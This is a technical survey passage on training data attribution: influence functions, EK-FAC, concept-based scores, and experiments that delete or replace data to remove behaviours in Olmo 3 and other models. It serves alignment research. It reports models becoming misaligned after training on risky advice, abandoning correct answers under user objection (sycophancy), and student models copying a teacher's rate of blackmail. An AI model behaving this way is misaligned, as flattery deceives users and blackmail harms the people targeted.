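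A high score is therefore a poor reason to keep an example. When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, removing many of the lowest-scoring images hardly affected accuracy. But when they removed more than 80% of the images this way, accuracy was lower than when they removed the same number of the highest-scoring images. The high-scoring images that remained were mostly odd or ambiguous, and a network with so little data learns more from typical ones.

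### The link to influence functions

An influence function starts from the same change in weights but asks about one behaviour. Let φ(w) be a number that describes the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the assistant declines to write the misleading reference. Give the example z a weight β in the training loss, so that β is 1 in the original run and 0 if the developer leaves z out. At the end of training the gradient of the total loss is zero, and it has to stay zero as β changes. This requires

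H (dw/dβ) + g = 0,

where g is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving for dw/dβ and applying the chain rule gives

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹g.

If the effect of removing z entirely is in proportion to the effect of a small change in β, then Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g. The two measures become

influence ≈ ∇φᵀΔ and sample information = ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

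Influence is the part of Δ that affects one behaviour, and its sign indicates whether the example encourages or discourages that behaviour. Sample information is the squared length of the whole of Δ, so it has no sign.

Suppose a model has two weights, one for honesty and one for layout. The honesty weight equals the log-odds that the model declines to write the reference, and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1.

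| Training example | Change in honesty weight | Change in layout weight | Sample information (bits) | Influence on honesty (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer set out as an elaborate table | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 0 |
| A refusal to write a misleading reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | +0.5 |
| False praise for a novel | −0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.5 |

The elaborate table has 36 times as much sample information as either the refusal or the false praise, but no influence on honesty. The refusal and the false praise have equal sample information and opposite effects on honesty. If the assistant would otherwise decline half the time, the refusal raises that rate to 62% and the false praise lowers it to 38%. Functional sample information, averaged only over prompts about honesty, would be zero for the elaborate table but would still be equal for the refusal and the false praise.

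Low sample information limits influence. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the influence can't exceed 2 × SI × ∇φᵀΣ∇φ, where SI is the sample information in nats. An example that hardly moves the weights can have a large effect only on a behaviour that is very sensitive to them. A developer could therefore use sample information to discard examples that can't matter much, then use influence to find out how the rest affect behaviour.

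The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian H has an inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that the Hessians of large networks have no inverse, because their weights can change in many directions without changing the loss. The usual fix, damping, adds a constant γ to the diagonal of H. This has the same effect as penalising changes to the trained weights, so the result depends partly on the developer's choice of γ.

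### EK-FAC

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store for a large model. The established workaround is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries, compared with 34 million in the two smaller matrices combined.

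A developer estimates these matrices from a sample of data and decomposes each one once, which takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. Scoring n training examples against q queries (test examples, such as a prompt with the reply under investigation) then takes time proportional to n × q, if the developer recomputes the training gradients for each query. This initial work is worthwhile when there are many queries. Using more data for the estimates will not remove the error from the simplified structure. Kreer and colleagues note that EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, which excludes normalisation layers, among others.

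### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by considering many networks near the trained one. Each set of weights w gets a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, βᵢ is that example's weight, and w\* is the trained network. Networks with a low training loss are more probable, and the last term favours those close to w\*. The influence of z is the rate at which the average of φ changes with β, the weight on z. A small increase in β multiplies each network's probability by a factor that shrinks as its loss on z grows, and the probabilities then have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The derivative is

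d(average of φ)/dβ = −(average of φℓ − average of φ × average of ℓ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ),

where ℓ is the loss on z.

For example, suppose three equally probable networks have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the refusal, and their log-odds of declining to write the reference are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The networks that fit the refusal better are also more honest. The covariance is −0.067, so the refusal has an influence of +0.067 on honesty. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical formula is the leading term of this covariance in models where the formula is valid.

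The method draws the networks by taking small training steps with added noise, starting from w\*, and records the losses on all the training examples and queries after each step. It works on any differentiable network and needs no initial computation to fit matrices. Its running time is proportional to the number of draws multiplied by n + q. It can also score individual tokens all at once. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". Token scores could show which sentence of a reply matters in an alignment example.

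Retraining is the best test of such scores. Kreer and colleagues trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses. Over five repetitions of the experiment, Bayesian influence and EK-FAC were about equally accurate. EK-FAC was slightly better with larger datasets and Bayesian influence with smaller ones, and both beat two methods that need less computation. EK-FAC was about five times as fast as Bayesian influence on these networks, which had only about 2 million parameters.

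On language models, the evidence for Bayesian influence is mixed. On the largest Pythia models tested, it took about a hundredth of the time that EK-FAC did to score 400 training sequences against 18 queries, using 2,000 draws. That test didn't measure accuracy, because retraining the models would have taken too much compute. In the one language model that was retrained, with 14 million parameters, Bayesian influence predicted the results less well than EK-FAC. The paper attributes this to the sampling, which depends on settings that nobody yet knows how to choose well. The evidence for the method's speed therefore comes from large language models, while the evidence for its accuracy comes from small image classifiers, so a developer who wanted both would be relying on an untested combination.

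### Influence on a concept

An ordinary influence score depends on the exact words of the query. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a misaligned Qwen model about revenge. The model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When the researchers grouped the influential training data by topic, they found that the influence function had picked out legal terms, tax relief and food, which have little to do with what is wrong with the answer.

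Concept Influence replaces the query's loss with the activity of a concept inside the network. Let a(x) be the list of numbers that gives one layer's activity on an input x, and let v be a direction in that layer that represents a trait, such as the "evil" persona. The behaviour φ in the influence formula becomes the dot product v · a(x). For the same question about revenge, this method identified training examples about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime. Almost all of the influence came from the malicious half of the training data.

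The method still needs the inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from it. They first replace H with the identity matrix, as though the loss were equally curved in every direction. By the chain rule, and leaving the sign aside, the influence is then

vᵀ J_query J_zᵀ ∇ₐℓ,

where each J records how the layer's activity on that input responds to the weights, and ∇ₐℓ is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activity. They next replace the product of the two J matrices with the identity, which removes the query altogether. What remains measures how strongly training on z pushes the activity along v. Finally, they estimate the push by comparing the training reply y with the reply y′ that the model would have written itself:

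projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)).

Dropping the model's own reply leaves v · a(x, y), which they call the vector filter.

Each step saves time but loses some information. Replacing the gradient with a difference in activity is the loosest approximation, because it relies on an argument that the two should point the same way. The vector filter also ignores how the model would already reply. If a training reply has a projection of 5 and the model's own reply has one of 4.8, the filter gives the training reply a score of 5, even though the projection difference is only 0.2 and training on that reply would teach the model almost nothing new.

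| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out computing the inverse Hessian, so the actual time saved is larger. When Kowal and colleagues filtered four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and retrained, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, which look nothing like the "evil" trait.

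The filter did best on more ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. These differences in "evil" scores are small, and only 2% to 3% of the dataset's content is toxic.

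All these concept scores depend on finding the right direction. A direction for "evil" is of little use for measuring a value such as tact, and if v mixes honesty with bluntness, the scores will mix them too.

### How far the methods agree

Methods that measure the same property of an example should rank examples similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods from four families. One family uses gradients, including a version adjusted by the Hessian. The other three compare texts by the model's internal activity, by embeddings from separate models, or by the number of words they share. They fine-tuned seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, and scored 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 model-task pairs.

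One study compared methods in pairs, testing whether the gap between one method's scores for two documents could predict which document the other method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for some pairs within the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method counted shared words and the other compared embeddings. Two gradient methods, though in the same family, predicted each other's rankings with just 56% accuracy on general instruction-tuning data, the closest of the study's five tasks to alignment training.

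Rank correlations over all the documents were weaker still. The Hessian-adjusted method's rankings had almost no correlation with those of the simpler gradient methods, although each usually predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking. Another possible explanation is that their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would pass as well as two that agree. In a study of values, two such opposing methods would disagree on whether an example encourages or discourages honesty.

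The researchers also read some of the closest matches. Methods that count shared words often matched documents because the documents used the same prompt template. Methods based on gradients, internal activity or embeddings often matched refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the assistant says what it won't or can't do. If an audit mixed up examples in a similar way, a harmless factual reply could look like a source of the model's caution.

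Kowal and colleagues found a similar disagreement between methods on their own data. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence use the same inverse Hessian, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Neither study shows which method is right when two disagree, and Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did no retraining. Two auditors using methods from different families would often blame different examples, so a claim that an example is influential should name the method used.

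### How far an example's worth depends on the model

In DPO, a preference pair has less effect on a model that already ranks it correctly. The pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(m), where m is the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 when m reaches 4. The direction of the gradient also differs between models. A pair that rewards tact might improve a blunt assistant but push an already tactful one towards flattery.

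Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the quality of a preference pair depends partly on the model being trained, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. They trained several models with DPO on a full public dataset and, separately, on the 64% of its pairs selected using GPT-4's scores. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, training on the selected pairs instead of the full dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate over its SFT version from 73.8% to 80.3%, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%.

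The drop on Vicuna-Bench amounts to about eight questions, because the benchmark has only 80. On AlpacaEval, which has 805, Llama's win rate rose by 2.7 points and Qwen's changed by less than 0.1. The results are good evidence that the same selection can help one model more than another, and weaker evidence that it does harm. They also concern sets of tens of thousands of pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain models with and without a single pair, so the claim about individual pairs rests on influence scores.

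Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs by how well each one's gradient matched the average gradient on a validation set, again replacing the Hessian with the identity. They continued training two small models on the lowest, middle and highest thirds separately. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The highest third helped at first, but the loss on new pairs later rose because the models became very confident about some pairs at the expense of others. Only the middle third kept improving both the loss and the average margin between chosen and rejected replies. Their explanation is that people disagree about preferences, so the validation labels contain errors, and the highest-scoring pairs partly match those errors.

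Scoring the 5,000 pairs took almost 10 hours for a model with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients with two quantities that need only forward passes, the margin m and the drop in a pair's loss when the model trains on the validation set. Selecting the pairs in the middle range of both took 5 minutes. This kept 50% to 64% of the pairs, and across their models and benchmarks, training on those pairs gave win rates that were on average 13.6% higher, in relative terms, than training on all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, the average win rate rose from 77.8% to 86.6%. The rule discards pairs with very small margins, which Qi and colleagues recommend keeping. The two studies used different models to compute the margins, which may explain the conflict if a pair's usefulness depends on the model.

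However, an example's score depends only partly on the network used to compute it. Harutyunyan found a correlation of about 0.45 between the functional sample information of the same images in two quite different architectures. With a single architecture and a new random start for its final layer, the correlation was about 0.36. When the researchers removed images based on one network's scores and trained a deeper network on the rest, the results resembled those for a single network. Zhang and colleagues also found that their selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. Scores from a small model are therefore a reasonable first guess for a larger model in the same family, but a developer who switches to a different base model should recompute them.

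## When removing the top-ranked examples changes nothing

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour can score every training example for its influence on that behaviour, delete the highest-ranked examples, and train again. If the behaviour persists, the scores may be wrong. But deletion can also fail when every score is correct, because each score measures the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others.

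### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose an observer wants to learn how much weight a labeller gives to honesty. The prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and precision 1, and each of 100 examples gives an independent measurement of the weight, also with precision 1. Precisions add, so the observer ends with a precision of 101. Together the examples provide ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits. Removing any one of them leaves a precision of 100 and loses ½ log₂(101/100) = 0.007 bits.

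| Examples removed | Information lost (bits) | Estimated weight, if every measurement is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.989 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.987 |
| 90 | 1.60 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0 |

Deleting a quarter of the examples loses 6% of the information and hardly changes the estimate. Adding up the losses from removing each of the 100 examples individually understates the total, giving 0.7 bits, about a fifth of what the examples provide together. Scoring each example by what it would teach on its own overstates the total, since each would provide 0.5 bits, for a sum of 50 bits.

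Examples can also be synergistic, like the answers of the two annotators who might hold the same values. Each answer alone provided no information about whether their values matched, and both together provided 1 bit. Removing either answer loses the whole bit, so the two losses add up to 2 bits.

Ranking examples by the effect of removing them therefore undervalues redundant examples and gives each synergistic example credit for the whole effect. Ranking them by their effect in isolation overvalues redundant examples and gives synergistic ones no credit. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines both measures for sets of examples. Information loss is the rise in uncertainty about a prediction when the set is missing, and information gain is the fall in uncertainty from training on that set alone. The paper proves that the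 two measures converge when the examples are very noisy. If each of the 100 examples had a precision of 0.0001, either measure would give it about 0.00007 bits. Redundancy becomes severe when there is far more data than the model needs.

### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

In 2026 Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested the effect of deleting training examples on Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They began with the 7-billion-parameter version after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save compute, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset with the same mix of categories.

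They picked seven behaviours that this training seemed to produce: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling distressed users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. They tested each behaviour with its own set of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

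Rosser and Lee ranked the examples for each behaviour using four families of attribution method. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The third compared how training had changed that activity on each example and on the test questions. In the fourth, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read and scored each example. Rosser and Lee then deleted the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained the model, and compared the results with deleting the same number of examples at random.

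Refusal was the only behaviour that deletion clearly reduced. For the other six, removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random ones. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that run failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on the other behaviours were also close to those of the mid-trained model.

Only 50 examples, about 0.2%, used "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the top 10% removed 2,500 examples, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. For both-sides framing, the researchers also deleted progressively larger shares of the examples according to the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined, but random deletion reduced it just as fast.

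They then trained on a single category. Coding problems alone, or reasoning and science problems alone, produced every behaviour except refusal, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. When they added the top 25% of refusal examples to the coding problems, the model began to refuse, so those examples can cause refusals as well as predict them.

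Rosser and Lee also stripped the double asterisks that mark bold text from the data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is their least secure result. A reader who tried a quick replication commented on the post that the edit had covered only the coding data, and that removing bold from better-chosen examples did help. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, perhaps because the questions were different.

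### A control with a known source

These failures might only mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
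| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the source | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe can evidently detect a cause concentrated in one source. The control doesn't show that they could detect a cause spread thinly across many kinds of example, and half of this dataset was bad advice on a single subject. The activity method left more risky examples in place than EK-FAC did but produced half as much misalignment, so it also matters which examples remain.

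In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Retraining without a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential 20% reduced it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each retraining with 12 combinations of random seeds and data orders.

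The scores also ranked the middle of the dataset fairly well. When Paulo and colleagues trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranked examples, the tenths ranked as more influential generally produced more misalignment. But the dataset was highly redundant. Training on a random 5%, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Removing the worst examples first can therefore achieve very little if a few hundred bad ones remain.

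EK-FAC did better for Paulo and colleagues than in Rosser and Lee's control. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC was less accurate, but deleting examples by EK-FAC score changed misalignment at least as much as deleting them by classifier score. One possible reason is that Paulo and colleagues used a query that compared aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which cancels features that both answers share, such as being written in English.

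The Olmo 3 study has other limits. Its adapter gave a usable, assistant-like answer only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published model, and the models that scored low on a behaviour often scored low as assistants too. Some of the apparent changes in character may therefore reflect how often the model stayed on task. The researchers also handpicked the behaviours from those that appear after training on a 1% sample, which favours behaviours that need little data. Training all the parameters on the full dataset might teach values that this experiment could not detect. Most of the seven behaviours are habits of style or political framing, and none involves deceiving someone.

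### Taught or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their failures. SFT may teach the behaviours through faint traces spread over most of the data, or the mid-trained model may already contain the behaviours as part of one or more assistant personas, which almost any chat data elicits.

If the cause is spread through the data, the behaviour should weaken as examples are removed, regardless of which ones, and it should change if a different model writes the replies. If the behaviour was already present in the mid-trained model, that model should show it whenever it answers like an assistant, and it should matter little which model writes the replies. Under either explanation, removing the top-ranked examples should change nothing and training on coding problems may be enough to produce the behaviour, so the main results are consistent with both.

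Further tests suggest that most of the seven behaviours were already present before fine-tuning. The mid-trained model gave usable answers only 14.5% of the time. When Rosser and Lee made it begin its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model. The gap closed for some behaviours but remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal. They also cut off replies from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared, then had that model and the mid-trained model each continue them. Most behaviours appeared in both continuations, but refusal and validation of feelings seemed to be new.

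The model's training history makes this plausible. Mid-training included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that the developers also drew on for SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, says they applied the filters they had built for SFT data to mid-training data too.

Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments on the version that had only been pretrained. With four times as much training, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Deleting examples now worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings, and training on a single category reproduced the behaviours less fully. One would expect both changes if mid-training had supplied part of the persona.

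Even so, a behaviour that SFT teaches can be hard to remove. When training started from the mid-trained model, deleting examples reduced refusal but not validation of feelings, although SFT appears to have taught both. Coding problems rarely give a model a reason to refuse, so the remaining data may have had nothing to replace the deleted refusals. Validation of feelings may have persisted because warmth towards users has many more sources.

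The best evidence that a behavior's cause can be spread across many training examples comes from preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, but the researchers found no overt examples of this behavior among the DPO dataset's 260,000 pairs.

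In 125,000 of the pairs, the larger Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. When tested, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often. DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels produced a rate of 0.6%, well below where the model started. Both runs used the same prompts and replies, so a general effect of training on chat data can't explain the difference. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

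Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with a method that had previously reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after 30,000 pairs were deleted. This time, deleting the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method rated most sycophantic had little more effect than training on a random 25,000. About 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen3 set were enough for the full effect, which suggests that more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without changing the behaviour, so even perfect scores would be of little use to a developer who planned to delete 10%.

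These results don't refute Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation, because the two studies cover different behaviours and training methods. SFT on the chosen replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy. Both explanations may also apply to the same behaviour, for example if data from a sycophantic teacher strengthens a tendency the model already had.

Evidence from SFT on other models is similarly mixed. In Google DeepMind's filtering experiments, a student trained on replies from Gemini, Kimi or GLM tended to follow its teacher in how often it blackmailed someone or doubted that the year was 2026, but the teacher made little difference to how much negative emotion the student expressed. For both blackmail and doubts about the date, replacing Gemini's replies on a small set of prompts removed the trait, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The team points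 out that removing data is a poor way to trace a behaviour to its source when any large enough part of the data can cause it.

### Scoring groups of examples

The usual score for a group of examples is the sum of its members' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that these sums correlated well with the actual effects of removing groups from several datasets, although the predicted sizes were often badly wrong. They also showed that the correlation need not hold in general.

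In the Gaussian example, adding up the individual influences of 90 examples predicts that removing them will lower the estimated weight by 0.009. Removing them actually lowers it by 0.081, nine times as much, because each deletion makes the remaining examples more important.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples. Let f be a quantity that the developer wants to reduce, such as the loss on a set of honest replies, and let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. With N training examples, the estimated change in f from removing a group is

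(1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum. When f curves upwards, the second is positive for two examples that push the model the same way. If the developer adds the group instead of removing it, the first term changes sign and the second does not, so a second similar example brings less benefit than the first.

Suppose a model's honesty weight is 0, its target is 1, and f is half the squared distance to the target. Each of two similar examples would raise the weight by 0.3. Either one alone reduces f by 0.255, but together they reduce it by 0.42, which is less than the 0.51 you get by adding their separate reductions.

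The pairwise term can also be negative. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two examples with similar inputs are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. In alignment data, requests for a misleading job reference and for a frank one may look similar, but the assistant should decline the first and accept the second, so the model can learn from the two together where the boundary lies.

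On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores predicted the results of removing groups of examples and retraining much better than the usual sums did. Instruction data chosen with the corrected scores for Llama 3.1 8B did better than the alternatives on five of seven tasks, while data chosen by ordinary influence did worse than data chosen at random. The correction still adds up the individual shifts in the weights, so it would not fix the ninefold error in the Gaussian example.

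Tailor and colleagues select examples greedily instead of adding up individual scores. An image classifier trained on 500 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for those with the highest EK-FAC influence. Much of the shortfall for influence came from choosing too many images of the same classes. Choosing by information loss also did poorly, since examples that are hard to replace don't necessarily make a good training set on their own.

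A developer can also measure groups of examples directly. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats each original source of reinforcement-learning problems as one unit and compares the model's answers before and after training on it. The method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on many random subsets, then trains a scoring model to rank subsets by their measured effects. Sources and teachers are natural groups for studying values. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the identity of two teachers predicted sycophancy better than any ranking of the pairs.

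Sometimes a whole example is too large a unit to rank. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ranked lists of numbers that pass on a teacher model's favourite animal. For a preference for dogs in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on only the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. Rankings of whole examples were much less reliable, and on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 they had almost no effect for two of the three animals. A value may come from a few tokens scattered over many examples, in which case the developer should leave those tokens out of the loss and keep the rest of each example. In the paper, this worked better for some models and animals than for others.

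### Deciding what to remove

Before computing influence scores, a developer can test the starting model for the behaviour, counting only its usable answers. The developer can also train small models on random subsets of the data and on an unrelated category such as coding. If the behaviour appears in the starting model or after training on coding alone, deleting the top-ranked tenth of the data is unlikely to remove it. If a random quarter of the data produces the full behaviour, the developer would probably have to delete a very large share of the data or choose the deleted examples very precisely.

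Deletion makes most sense when a behaviour comes from an identifiable source that other examples can't replace, as refusal seems to in Olmo 3. The developer should then try to remove all of it, since a few hundred bad examples may be enough to teach the behaviour. A language-model judge is a sensible first choice when a reader can see the bad content, and a probe takes less compute. Influence scores are more useful for finding which of many similar examples do the most harm.

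When a behaviour has many sources, replacing data is more promising than deleting it. Google DeepMind replaced the replies to selected prompts, and Blank and colleagues suggest choosing similarly sycophantic teachers for the two replies in each preference pair. The retrained model should still work as an assistant, because a broken model can seem to have lost almost any trait.

Specific knowledge is easier to remove than a general disposition. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered material related to biological weapons out of pretraining data, and the models remained noticeably worse at questions on the subject even after training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. A disposition is harder to remove because almost any reply from an assistant gives some evidence of its character, while ordinary text is unlikely to supply the missing technical facts.

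## Auditing an alignment training set

An auditor often doesn't know which behaviour to look for, unlike a developer who deletes examples to remove a known one. A typical task is to judge whether training on several hundred thousand preference pairs will shift a model's values in an unwanted way. The auditor has time to read a few hundred pairs and money for a few training runs, so the choice of what to check matters a great deal.

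### What an inspection is worth

In decision theory, the value of information of a check is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the decision that follows:

value of information = minₐ E[cost(a)] − Σ_y p(y) minₐ E[cost(a) | y],

where a is the decision and y is what the check finds. A check that can't change the decision is worth nothing, even if it provides some information.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dataset teaches flattery. Correcting a flattering model after training would cost $100,000. Relabelling the suspect pairs beforehand would cost $30,000 and prevent the problem. Without any check, the auditor approves the dataset, because the expected cost of approving it is $20,000, which is less than the cost of relabelling.

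The auditor can start by reading one pair, such as the pair with the most influence on flattery or a random pair in which a user asks for feedback.

| Pair to read | Chance that it rewards flattery, if the dataset teaches flattery | Same chance, if the dataset doesn't | Information (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | $0 |
| Random request for feedback | 60% | 5% | 0.21 | $7,200 |

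In any dataset, the pair that ranks highest for flattery will usually reward it, even if thousands of others discourage it. Finding that this pair rewards flattery therefore raises the auditor's estimate only from 20% to 22%, and the auditor still approves. If a randomly chosen pair rewards flattery, the estimate rises to 75% and the auditor orders the relabelling.

Knowing for certain would be worth $14,000 here, so no check can be worth more than that. Reading ten random requests for feedback would be worth about $13,600 if the pairs are independent. An influence ranking becomes more useful once the auditor has decided that something is wrong and wants to know which examples to change.

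These figures hold only if an auditor can recognise the problem when reading the data. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of sycophancy in the preference data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. With a dataset like that, an auditor would be equally likely to see sycophancy in the examples whether or not they taught it, so the auditor would learn nothing from reading them and would need evidence from the model itself.

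### Predicting value changes before training

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to predict changes in values from the training data and the starting model alone. They first measured how the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed during post-training. Their test has 43,960 user queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. The values include "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". Each query comes with 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. A language-model judge used these to decide which value Olmo's answer favoured more. The researchers then used a Bradley-Terry model to score how strongly Olmo's answers favoured each value relative to the others.

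Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT, then fell during DPO. Instruction SFT and DPO changed the ranking of values most. An earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check.

To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example as a vector u. For a preference pair, u is the model's internal activity on the chosen reply minus its activity on the rejected one. For an SFT example, it is the difference that Kowal and colleagues use, between the training reply and the model's own. They also built a vector v for each value from the sample answers. The predicted shift in a value is the average projection over the n examples in the dataset:

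(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · v.

Only the ranking of these averages is meaningful. A value's vector may have a large generic component that almost any dataset would push the model along, so a positive average doesn't show that the value will rise.

The predicted changes correlated positively with the actual changes for most of the models tested, although the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Predictions from internal activity were the most consistent and worked best for DPO. Text embeddings from a separate model worked better for SFT, but they failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on that code lowered some safety-related values, which the text of ordinary coding requests did not indicate. Predictions from internal activity were moderately accurate.

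Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, as one would expect of an average. In a dataset of 260,000 pairs, a 1% sample contains 2,600, and the standard error of their average is about a fiftieth of the standard deviation across pairs. Averaging lets the method run with little compute, but it also means the method captures only what is common in the data. If 220 examples out of 940,000 teach something unusual, a 1% sample will contain about two of them.

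Much of the predictive success may come from one trait, the tendency to refuse. For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the sample answers that favour the value most are nearly all refusals. Among 12 leading models, the Claude models tended to score highly on values with many such refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed a strong tendency to score low on them. An auditor could easily mistake a model that refuses more for one whose values have changed in dozens of ways. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the same values still tended to move together, though less strongly. The researchers suspect that a broader safety trait links these values.

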